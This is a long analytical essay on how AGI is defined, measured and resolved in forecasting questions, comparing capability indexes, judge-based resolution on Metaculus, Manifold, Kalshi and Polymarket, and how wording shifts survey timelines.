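Whether a model will score 170 by the end of 2026 therefore depends mostly on whether a developer releases another strong model in the autumn, whether Epoch AI evaluates it in time, and how the estimates change. A question about a score of 200 is a better measure of long-run progress, but forecasting it relies on a trend that has changed before. The best models without step-by-step reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. Extending that rate from Gemini 1.5 Pro's score of 132.7 in September 2024 would have given a prediction of about 145 for September 2026, which is 22 points too low.

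None of these thresholds is known to correspond to AGI. Epoch AI calls absolute ECI values "meaningless by themselves" and recommends comparing models instead. The index also has no maximum score that could serve as a natural threshold. If one forecaster thinks AGI will score 180 and another thinks 200, their forecast dates for AGI will differ by about 16 or 17 months even if they agree on how fast scores will rise.

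Ho and colleagues tried to make the numbers easier to interpret by converting them to time horizons. Their extrapolation to October 2028 gave a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The conversion gives the score a practical meaning, but the result is very imprecise and is limited by the narrow focus of METR's tasks.

A single number also hides differences between models. In the paper's data, Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and lower on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. The choice of tests also affects the score, since splitting one test into two similar ones would roughly double its weight. Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for fields such as software and mathematics, which its *Domain-specific ECI* presents as a way to see how the selection of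 tests influences a model's score.

The ECI predicts scores on most of its tests fairly well, so it is a good summary of what those tests have in common. But lacking an ability that none of them covers doesn't lower a model's score. This limitation matters more for judging whether a system is AGI than for tracking progress.

### An index of ten human abilities

The other kind of index starts with a list of abilities that a general intelligence should have. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. Its many authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, one of its best-known critics. The paper takes its list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on human ability tests. The list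 leaves out physical skills, so slow progress in robotics can't delay the result.

Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, and 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Points GPT-5 lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
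| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **43** |

The total rose by 30 points in 29 months. There is good reason to doubt that it will keep rising at that pace, which would bring it to 100 in early 2029. GPT-5 gained nothing over GPT-4 in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed, and those three abilities account for 23 of the 43 missing points. Mathematics and reading, which contributed a third of the gains, are already at their maximum scores.

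Later scores are hard to find. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still took its profile of AI abilities from the 2025 table. So the AGI score has no equivalent of Epoch AI's regularly updated leaderboard, and a forecasting question that relied on it would need someone to grade the AI systems.

That grader would have a lot of freedom. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so that people can use the best tests available at the time. This makes the index harder to train for, but they accept that different graders could give different scores. Memory storage is likely to be the hardest ability to grade. One of its tasks is to summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user shared the day before, which an AI could do by saving notes to a file. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against mistaking such workarounds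 for the ability itself, because they may fail over weeks of accumulated experience. A question would have to specify which memory tools are allowed and how long the AI has to remember.

### Averaging and minimum rules

A system with full marks on nine of the ten abilities and zero on long-term memory storage would average 90% but retain nothing it learned the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example, call the problem a form of "amnesia", and recommend reporting the ten separate scores along with the total.

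Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that averaging is the wrong rule because it lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p).

When p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average of the ten scores. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the scores' product, and as p goes to minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. Fourati's measure averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

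| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −1 | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% |

The 58% is a point higher than the total in the current version of *A Definition of AGI*, so Fourati probably used an earlier version. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% only because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number; otherwise it would be zero.

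Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to the roughly 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence, because the two percentages measure different things. The best ARC-AGI-2 score passed 90% within a year, and that rise is little evidence that the model can remember last week. His argument about missing abilities is much better and doesn't need the comparison. On his measure, the system with nine perfect scores and no memory would drop from 90% to just under 40%.

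A strict minimum rule would give that system zero. It would also give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero, showing no progress between them. It would even reject a blind person who scored zero on visual processing but did very well on everything else, though nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Setting a minimum for every ability makes sense only if every ability on the list is essential, which is easier to argue for memory than for sight or the speed of moving a mouse pointer.

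A combined rule avoids some of these problems. A question could require an average of at least 90% and at least 50% on each ability. The system without memory fails the second condition. A mediocre system with 60% on everything fails the first. If the average has to be very high, the second condition becomes unnecessary, because with ten equally weighted abilities an average of T guarantees that the lowest score is at least

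10 × T − 900%.

An average of 95% therefore guarantees at least 50% on every ability, and 99% guarantees at least 90%. An average of 90% allows a score of zero on one ability, so a separate minimum makes the most difference at that level.

Requiring at least 50% on each ability, like the old minimum for each MMLU subject, makes the result more sensitive to grading errors. Suppose a system has true scores of 55% on two abilities and 100% on the other eight, for an average of 91%. If grading errors on the two weaker abilities have a standard deviation of 5 points, there is a 29% chance that the system scores below 50% on at least one of them. Independent graders and repeated tests would reduce that risk.

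Setting a minimum score for each of the ten abilities can also miss weaknesses within an ability. GPT-5 scores 4 out of 10 for memory retrieval because it got 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas fluently and none of the 4 for avoiding made-up facts. It would still pass a 40% minimum on retrieval. A question writer who cares about a specific weakness, such as invented facts or a lack of lasting memory, should write a separate condition for it.

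### Metaculus's indexes of forecasts

Metaculus has indexes too, but they combine forecasts instead of test results. The author of an index chooses several forecasting questions about a broad topic, gives each a weight, and decides whether a Yes should raise or lower the total. According to Metaculus, the result is a weighted average on a scale from −100 to 100. If p is the forecast probability of Yes and w is the weight, negative when Yes is bad news, a natural formula is

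index = 100 × (sum of w × (2p − 1)) / (sum of the weights, ignoring minus signs).

Suppose a safety law has a weight of 3 and a 60% chance, a public register of AI accidents has a weight of 2 and a 70% chance, and a harmful event has a weight of −1 and a 40% chance. The index is then 100 × (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.2)/6, or about 27.

The best known of these, the AGI Readiness Index, came from a workshop at The Curve, an AI conference. Metaculus asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive in 2030 and to choose what they would most want to know about the world just before it did. They settled on eight questions and divided points among them. Two tied for first: whether the law would require AI companies to follow their own safety policies, accept outside audits and be transparent, and whether there would be a public list of AI safety incidents.

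The index measures how well society has prepared for AGI, and it assumes a date for AGI's arrival. A new law could raise the index even if no AI system had improved. A sudden advance in AI could leave it unchanged, or lower it if forecasters thought the advance left less time to pass laws.

Someone could use the same method for AGI by combining forecasts on a conversation test, remote work, economic growth and other criteria. No single odd requirement would determine the result, as *Montezuma's Revenge* may do in the first Metaculus question. But like any average, the index would hide differences between the forecasts. With five equally weighted criteria, a value of 60 could mean that forecasters give each one an 80% chance, or that they are certain of four and consider the fifth impossible.

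## Leaving the decision to experts, developers or moderators

Even with a capability index, somebody has to decide which score counts as AGI. Other designs rely on judgement more openly. Metaculus has people rule on whether a system has met written criteria. The Forecasting Research Institute asks what its own panel will conclude about AGI, and contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket depend on whether a company announces it.

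### Small votes on written criteria

Anthony and two experts he picks vote on disputes over his 2020 question about weakly general AI. They can decide whether a conversation test was good enough, but they can't reject a system that passes all four tests just because it doesn't seem very general.

With so few votes, Anthony's own opinion matters a lot. Suppose 40% of qualified experts would accept a disputed system and he picks two of them at random. If he accepts the system himself, only one of them needs to agree, and the chance of a Yes is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. If he rejects it, both experts must accept it, and the chance drops to 0.4², or 16%. He also doesn't have to pick the experts at random. Because the question can stay open until 2200, someone else may have to choose them.

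Barnett's 2022 question about a long Turing test lets Metaculus's administrators judge the quality of the test. The site can replace administrators who leave, so they are a safer choice than a single user for a question that may run for decades. But forecasters have to guess how strict the administrators of 2035 will be.

### A verdict from a large panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey, LEAP, asks whether most of its panel will agree that AGI exists. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. An AI as good as a typical lawyer, accountant and engineer would fall short, although many people would call it generally intelligent. No panelist can check every occupation, so the votes will probably rest on general impressions and the evidence available at the time.

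With a majority vote, the answer is the date when the median panelist is convinced. Enthusiasts who say yes years early don't determine it, and neither do people who never say yes. A large panel also makes the result depend much less on who happens to be chosen. If 40% of experts would say yes, three drawn at random have a 35% chance of producing a Yes majority. The chance falls to 15% with 25 experts and below 0.1% with 301.

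A larger panel doesn't help if the institute recruits from a group with unusual views. Experts still disagree sharply. A *Nature* article from February 2026, which a trader linked to on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, argues that AI already has human-level intelligence. A panel of people who share that view might settle a loosely worded AGI question at once.

A public poll takes less effort to run. Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?* depends on a separate poll about each year, but the creator went on hiatus before running the one for 2024, and a trader made it instead. Whoever makes the poll also influences who sees it and votes.

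### The markets whose creator left

The Manifold user RemNi created 25 markets that share one description of AGI, from "Did AGI emerge in 2023?" to "Will we get AGI before 2048?" Under that description, an AGI can apply its intelligence to a wide variety of problems, learn quickly and learn from experience. The description doesn't specify a test or a judge. Early on, a commenter who appears to be RemNi wrote that they hadn't yet found criteria that "really clicks with me", and that they planned to stay close to the general consensus and add a list later. RemNi then deleted the account without adding one.

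By April 2025 dreev, a moderator who also runs the AGI market based on remote work, was asking traders what to do. The debate on Manifold produced four main proposals.

| Proposal | Argument for it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the "High Quality Turing Test" market | Manifold's AGI clock already uses it | It drops the requirement to learn from experience |
| Copy one of Metaculus's two harder questions | The criteria are already in writing | They don't test long-term autonomy, and somebody has to run the tests |
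| Require a drop-in remote worker | It seemed closest to RemNi's description | An AI might do a job without learning quickly |
| Cancel the markets | Traders could start again with clear rules | People would lose profits they had made years earlier |

Even the original wording was ambiguous. One trader pointed out that "learn from experience" could mean that a system constantly retrains itself, or only that it takes extensive notes. An account run by three Claude Opus 4.6 agents later took the stricter view in a comment on the 2027 market, citing the agents' dependence on notes as a reason they weren't AGI.

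The choice of definition mattered because people had already bet. One trader was betting because he considered Turing tests a poor criterion and assumed the market would resolve Yes only when AGI was obvious to ordinary people. Another bought 4,000 mana of No, which moved the price from 10% to 5%. dreev had the impression that many had bet No because RemNi seemed unlikely to accept any Turing test, so switching to one would have changed the terms of their bets.

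dreev had a stake too. He disclosed on Manifold that he was betting heavily on No and expected the remote-worker definition to be harder to satisfy than the Turing test. He joked that his "ironic bias" was to choose the Turing test so that nobody could accuse him of favouring his own bets. One trader had already asked for moderators without positions in any of the related markets, partly because people were trading on the gap between these markets and their possible replacements.

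Suppose AI has a 60% chance of meeting the Turing-test definition by some date and a 10% chance of meeting the remote-worker definition, and traders think the moderators are equally likely to choose either. The fair price is then 35%, which isn't the probability of AGI under either definition. When the moderators decide, the price will rise to 60% or fall to 10%, even if nothing has happened in AI.

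On 2 November 2025 another moderator, Stralor, made dreev's market the baseline for RemNi's. If dreev's market resolves No for a given year and every earlier one, RemNi's market for that year also resolves No. If dreev's market resolves Yes, the moderators will "dig into the nitty gritty" before they decide. RemNi's market therefore resolves Yes only if dreev's does and the moderators agree with that result. If traders give dreev's market a 10% chance of Yes and expect the moderators to agree 70% of the time, RemNi's market should trade at 7%.

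This outcome fits what the traders in the comments thought they had bet on, but it also suits dreev's own bets. The second look lets the moderators ask whether the system really learns. Dreev still trades in the baseline market and was still revising its definition, though he has promised to explain his reasoning, listen to objections and hand the final decision to someone else if necessary. A finished definition and a moderator with no position in the market would have been better, but nobody had offered both.

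The change of judge may already have affected prices. When a trader asked why the 2027 market had dropped, one person replied that people had realised moderators would resolve it and would be "predictably more conservative". Another trader blamed fading excitement about new models.

### Contracts that wait for an announcement

Some contracts don't require any assessment of an AI system. *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a page from the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare, gives the rules of a Kalshi contract that resolves Yes if any company officially announces that it has achieved or developed AGI. The announcement has to come after the contract opened and before 1 January 2031. A claim of "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" technology doesn't count. The company can be private if at least two of the news organisations listed in the contract have covered its finances or corporate profile.

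These rules are clear and easy to apply, but they let the least cautious company decide the outcome. A start-up with two newspaper profiles could settle the contract by issuing a press release. In June 2026 traders gave a 64% chance of an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. If no company has made the claim by the start of 2030, those prices imply only a 7% chance (2/29) that one will do so that year. That would be a strange forecast for a technology that keeps improving, though thin trading could explain it.

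According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a second Kalshi contract resolves Yes if OpenAI announces by the end of 2029 that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is the only source for the outcome. In April 2026 the contract's price was 44%.

Polymarket's version has an end-of-2026 deadline. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) lists a system called UMA's Optimistic Oracle as the arbitrator. Someone proposes an answer and backs it with a deposit, and if anyone disputes the answer, holders of UMA's digital token vote. An earlier Metaculus question of this kind, on whether OpenAI would call GPT-5 AGI, resolved No.

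The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed that whether a developer has declared AGI can depend on its exact words. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Siegler sums up Brockman's answer as "yes-ish". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's statement as a claim about a period of history and concludes that OpenAI didn't officially declare AGI.

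Brockman came closer when he said in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then announced that "AGI has arrived". Neither remark seems to satisfy the broader Kalshi contract, because Brockman gave a personal opinion and Huang didn't say which company had achieved it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

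### What a developer gains from the word

OpenAI once had a direct financial reason to declare AGI, because under its deal with Microsoft it would stop sharing revenue when it was judged to have reached AGI. Microsoft had the opposite interest. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration.

The panel no longer seems to have anything to decide. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* reports that an amendment on 27 April 2026 made the payments run through 2030 regardless of technical progress, and in September Brockman said there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". This is a loss for forecasters, because a verdict from independent experts, with a rich company on each side looking for mistakes, would have been a better basis for a question than a press release.

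The deal also shows that a commercial definition of AGI can depend on something very different from intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The 2023 contract reportedly defined it as the ability to generate at least $100 billion in profit. A narrow system that designed one hugely successful drug might meet the contract's definition while falling far short of the charter's.

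Siegler argues that with the payments settled, OpenAI can use "AGI" for marketing at no cost. The company still has reasons to avoid the word. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that claiming AGI has arrived helps a company raise money, while denying it helps limit regulation, and that the same company can do both for different audiences. A contract that resolves on OpenAI's announcement is therefore partly a forecast of the company's legal and fundraising decisions.

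Developers also choose which evidence to present. Tech Trenches found no GDPval score in Astra's launch materials, although GDPval is OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work and is closer to the charter's definition of AGI than a mathematics exam. The omission doesn't show that Astra did badly, but an independent judge could have asked for the score. A contract that resolves on an announcement provides no way to request it.

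Executives' standards are also hard to determine. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that earlier in 2026 Brockman said he was "70 to 80% there". Huang had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI existed, but his example was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Astra may explain why Brockman changed his mind, but he had no fixed test to show whether the model had improved enough or his standard had dropped.

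Employees who know what a company will announce could also bet on it. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that AI companies are scrambling to stop staff from trading on confidential information, and that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million in a week. The broader Kalshi contract bans traders who have such information, but enforcing the ban is harder than writing it. With an announcement contract, a few people inside the company also write the announcement that settles the bet.

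### A framework for comparing definitions

Aguilera Briones proposes a way to compare definitions before anyone relies on them. The framework, DAF-AGI, rates a definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

1. *Operationalizability.* Could competent people turn it into a test and agree on the result?
2. *Generality.* Does it require breadth across areas fixed in advance, or success in conditions the system hasn't prepared for?
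3. *Explicitness on autonomy.* Does it state whether the AI must set its own goals? Either answer is acceptable, but silence isn't.
4. *Reference standard.* Does it specify whom or what the AI has to match? "Better than a human" could refer to an average adult or an expert.
5. *Procedural stability.* Does the same rule give comparable verdicts over time, without changes after the results are known?

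A separate audit of authority records who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may revise the rule. Aguilera Briones doesn't score the audit or add the five ratings together, because a total could hide the fact that a company with a stake in the verdict controls a technically strong definition.

| Type of definition | Test | Generality | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
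|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of performance and breadth (Google DeepMind) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Ten human abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency at learning new skills (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

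The framework helps identify what an argument leaves out. Aguilera Briones applies it to the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks. Only the first type of definition can support that claim, and only if people accept the chosen tasks as broad enough. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare AI with a well-educated adult, but they reach the opposite conclusion because they require it to match the adult across all ten abilities, and the systems they graded failed on memory.

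The paper uses a 24% score on ARC-AGI-2 to show that AI systems were poor at unfamiliar puzzles, but the best score has since passed 90%. The outdated score affects the paper's verdict on current systems more than its ratings of the definitions. A bigger weakness is that one person chose and rated all the definitions, and nobody else has yet checked whether they would give the same ratings.

The last two rows of the table are identical, although one definition measures a wide range of abilities and the other measures how efficiently a system learns. A question writer can therefore use the framework to establish that both definitions are clear enough to use, but not to judge which is closer to general intelligence. Aguilera Briones designed the framework for public verdicts and expects forecasters to weigh its criteria differently, giving more credit to definitions linked to measurable trends.

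The audit is more directly useful for forecasting questions. Under Kalshi's OpenAI contract, OpenAI can define AGI, benefits from the announcement, certifies its own claim and can change its definition at any time. dreev wrote the definition for RemNi's markets and has money on the result, but other moderators will review a Yes resolution and he has offered to let someone else make the final decision. Neither arrangement is independent, but the second protects traders far more.

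### Forecasting the judges

The best argument for relying on judgement is that a judge can still assess whether a system is AGI after AI systems have reached top scores on a test. A judge can also consider problems that nobody foresaw when the criteria were written. For example, a judge can notice that a system passed an exam by remembering the answers, or that it passes every exam but forgets what it did yesterday.

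Judges may change their standards as AI improves. dreev notes on Manifold that people once presumed grandmaster-level chess would require AGI. They may have been right to drop that idea, since chess programs turned out to be very narrow, but a forecaster still has to predict how many more times the judges will change their minds.

A simple model shows the effect. Let g be the gap between today's AI and what a judge would accept, b the yearly improvement in AI, and m the yearly rise in the judge's standard, all in the same units. If b is greater than m, the judge says yes after

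g / (b − m) years.

If an AI is 10 points below a judge's standard and improves by 5 points a year, it will meet the standard in two years if the standard stays fixed, or in four if the standard rises by 2.5 points a year. If the standard rises by 5 points a year, the judge will never say yes, however good the AI becomes. Two forecasters could agree completely about AI and still give dates years apart because they expect the judge's standard to rise at different rates.

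One remedy is to name the panel, and replacements for anyone who leaves, before forecasting starts. Members shouldn't bet on the question or work for a company whose system they may have to assess. The panel could also rate the same old system every year. If its rating of GPT-5 keeps falling although nobody has learned anything new about the system, the panel has raised its standard, and forecasters can see by how much.

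Another approach is to give the judges a fixed rubric. Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* requires a score above 95% on the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list. Hendrycks and colleagues can grade the system themselves, or a third party can do it in a comparable way. The system must be available to outside customers, and the score must appear within six months of the model's release. This deadline prevents endless regrading, but it creates a false negative if nobody grades an AGI in time. The graders still choose the tests for each ability.

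Some forecasters have proposed a *resolution council* for quantities that no agency records. This is a standing group that agrees in advance to publish its best estimate. It might estimate how many fewer hours of human work are needed to produce what people produced in 2023. This question is more precise than "Is it AGI?", so council members who dislike the term "AGI" can still agree on an answer. Answering it may take a small research project, which someone has to pay for, possibly decades after the question opens.

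## How forecasts change when the definition changes

The table lists recent median forecasts for AGI, or for something close to it, under seven definitions. The earliest is 2027 and the latest is 2098.

| Definition | Median | Forecasters | Date of copy or survey | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus 3479) | 3 September 2027 | about 1,800 | October 2026 (probable) | None |
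| Long adversarial Turing test (Metaculus 11861) | 10 May 2029 | 175 | 17 November 2025 | None |
| General AI (Metaculus 5121) | 8 November 2030 | about 1,900 | October 2026 (probable) | None |
| Transformative AI (Metaculus) | May 2040 | — | February 2026 | None |
| Machines better at every task (AI Impacts) | 2042 | some of 1,580 | December 2024 | Science continues undisrupted |
| Most of an expert panel agrees AGI exists (LEAP) | 2050 | panel of over 300 experts | April–May 2026 | It happens before 2100 |
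| Machines better at every occupation (AI Impacts) | 2098 | some of 1,580 | December 2024 | Science continues undisrupted |

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round. The two dates come from a Hungarian news report on it, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

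LEAP's median date of 2050 assumes that most panelists will agree AGI exists before 2100. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) put the median chance of that at 80%. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is only about 40%, so without the condition the median would be some way past 2050.

The wording, the forecasters and the date of the forecast all change from row to row, so the 71 years between the first and last rows don't measure the effect of the definition. A fairer comparison uses one platform at one time. In autumn 2025, the Metaculus medians were October 2027 for weakly general AI, May 2029 for the long Turing test and June 2033 for general AI. These dates span less than six years, but even this comparison is imperfect because the Turing test question had a tenth as many forecasters as the other two.

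### One tournament, several definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same pool of people two AGI questions in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The first was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The second was when one system would meet a list of criteria much like those of Metaculus's question 5121, but with *Montezuma's Revenge* in place of the model car. Hadshar reports the median forecasts for both questions.

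| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Date for the criteria list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1.0% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 |
| All experts | 3.0% | 45.5% | 85.0% | 2046 |
| Experts in the field | 9.0% | 46.0% | 87.0% | 2046 |

Between 27 and 32 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts answered the Bostrom question, including just 5 experts in the field. Between 32 and 34 superforecasters and 23 to 24 experts answered the other, including just 9 experts in the field.

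A straight line between the 2050 and 2100 figures gives a rough median date for the Bostrom question, which can be used to compare definitions and groups.

| Group | Criteria list | Bostrom affirms AGI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 | about 2077 | 17 years |
| All experts | 2046 | about 2056 | 10 years |
| Difference | 14 years | 21 years | |

Changing the definition therefore moved the date by 10 to 17 years, and changing the group moved it by 14 to 21 years. The groups were small, and the straight line is only a guess at how the probability rises. The superforecasters' uncertainty was also much larger than any of these differences. Their 90% range for the criteria list was 2035 to 2120.

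On 31 October 2022, when the tournament's forecasts closed, the median Metaculus forecast for question 5121 was 2040, which was 20 years earlier than the superforecasters' date for the tournament's list. The model car requirement in question 5121 should, if anything, make the Metaculus date later, so most of the gap probably comes from who was forecasting.

The tournament's follow-up survey used a third definition. AGI meant any scenario in which cheap AI systems can fully replace human labour, or in which AI changes the world about as profoundly. The median forecast for the chance of AGI by 2070 was 13% among 78 superforecasters, 25% among 59 experts and 20% among the 23 experts in the field.

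These answers are much lower than those for Bostrom's verdict. An event is at least as likely to happen by 2070 as by 2050, so on the Bostrom question the superforecasters' figure for 2070 would have to be at least 20.5%, and the experts' at least 45.5%. Replacing all human labour is a more demanding standard than persuading Bostrom, so lower answers make sense. But the survey didn't reward accuracy, and many of its respondents hadn't answered the Bostrom question, so some of the drop may have other causes.

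### Every task and every occupation

The largest known effect of wording comes from the AI Impacts surveys, which ask some researchers about tasks and others about occupations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first round, defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts describes "full automation of labor", the occupation version, as the point when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

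Researchers have put the date when machines can do every occupation decades after the date when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The first date should be no later than the second, because an occupation is made up of tasks.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

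Both wordings concern what machines could do, so slow adoption or regulation shouldn't explain the gap. "Every task" may make people think of exams and programming, while "every occupation" may make them think of surgeons, judges and priests. Or people may find it hard to imagine an economy without human jobs, and so answer a question about society instead of one about technical feasibility. Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers aren't sure why the gap is so large.

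The gap between the two wordings is much smaller for early dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 2,778 researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 10% chance that they would do so at every occupation by 2037. Those dates are ten years apart, compared with 69 years for the dates given a 50% chance. The choice of wording therefore matters less to a government preparing for an early arrival than the medians suggest.

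Older surveys also show how much a date can move without any change of definition. The first round, in 2016, had 352 respondents and a median date of 2061 for AI that can do every task. A separate survey in 2019 used "every or almost every task" and got 2060. Its organisers also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that this group's date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was so small that the change wasn't statistically significant. Differences of ten or fifteen years between small groups, like those in the tournament, should therefore be read cautiously.

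The method of combining answers can also change the forecast. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each AI Impacts respondent gives a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves, and both steps involve judgement. In the 2016 round they averaged the curves. Suppose five people put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 95%, 90%, 45%, 40% and 40%. The average is 62%, so the date at which the combined probability reaches 50% falls before 2050. The median is 45%, so a survey that reports medians, as the Forecasting Research Institute's mostly do, would put that date after 2050.

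AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 email addresses, and about 10% responded. Its researchers think employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample. If those employees expect faster AI progress, both dates would be earlier in a balanced sample, but their underrepresentation wouldn't explain the gap between the dates.

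### Whether forecasters follow the written criteria

A definition can change a forecast only if forecasters pay attention to it. Some may read "AGI" in a question's title and answer according to their own idea of it.

In one forum exchange, a report writer had interpreted Metaculus's forecast as being about a broader idea of AGI that the criteria seemed to imply. A critic replied that this depended on how much weight forecasters gave to the exact criteria and how much to the question's "vibe". The critic expected them to weigh the criteria heavily, so disliked seeing the forecast quoted as a date for "AGI" without qualification.

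In another dispute, one side thought that meeting the criteria for weakly general AI would indicate human-level ability at almost every kind of work, including AI research. The other side answered that a developer could train a model like GPT-5 further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. This would produce a single network, as the question requires, without making it any better at research. If forecasters are split between these readings, their combined forecast isn't reliable under either one.

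The same critic cited a Metaculus question about an AI that can build a programming system, which can in turn write a speech-recognition system "from scratch". Some commenters thought that existing models already qualified, since the training data and standard code are freely available. Others may have taken "from scratch" to require a new design. The question's background text discusses AI that improves itself, but the resolution criteria don't require the new system to be better than the old one.

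The tournament's follow-up survey included a nearly direct test, apparently by accident. Participants estimated the chance by 2070 of "transformative AI", which the survey defined by the 15% growth threshold. They also estimated the chance of the same growth by 2100, in a question that didn't mention AI.

| Group | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | The same growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (78) | 3.8% | 3% |
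| All experts (58) | 16% | 10% |
| Experts in the field (23) | 15% | 5% |

The second column is lower than the first in every group. It should be at least as high, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. If the same people had answered both questions consistently, the medians couldn't be in this order. The most likely explanation is that when respondents saw the label "transformative AI", they thought of powerful AI, which seemed fairly probable, but when they saw the plain question, they thought of economic statistics, in which such growth has never appeared.

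This evidence comes from a quick survey, and forecasters on a platform may behave differently. They can return to a question for years, argue about its criteria in the comments, and lose points if they ignore those criteria. The long stall in the forecast for weakly general AI is also easier to explain if many forecasters had *Montezuma's Revenge* and the discontinued Loebner Prize in mind. So the written criteria probably influence Metaculus forecasts, but nobody has measured how much the title also influences them.

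A platform could measure the label's effect with little effort by showing half of a group of new forecasters the criteria under the title "general AI" and the other half the same criteria under a neutral title such as "four-test system". Any difference between the two groups' forecasts larger than chance would be due to the label.

### Keeping a record across a redesign

When criteria become outdated, a platform can leave the old question open, edit it or open a successor. Metaculus has done all three with its AGI questions.

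Leaving the question open under one definition is valuable because forecasts from 2020 and 2026 are then about the same event. But as systems approach the criteria, the forecast starts to depend on who will run the tests.

Editing a question keeps its forecasters and comments together, but it can make earlier and later forecasts incomparable without readers noticing. Readers could largely correct for this if the platform published the date of the edit and the median forecast just before it and a week or two after. Little else usually changes in so short a time, so most of the difference would come from the new wording. This correction isn't possible for questions 3479 and 5121 because the dates of their edits are unclear.

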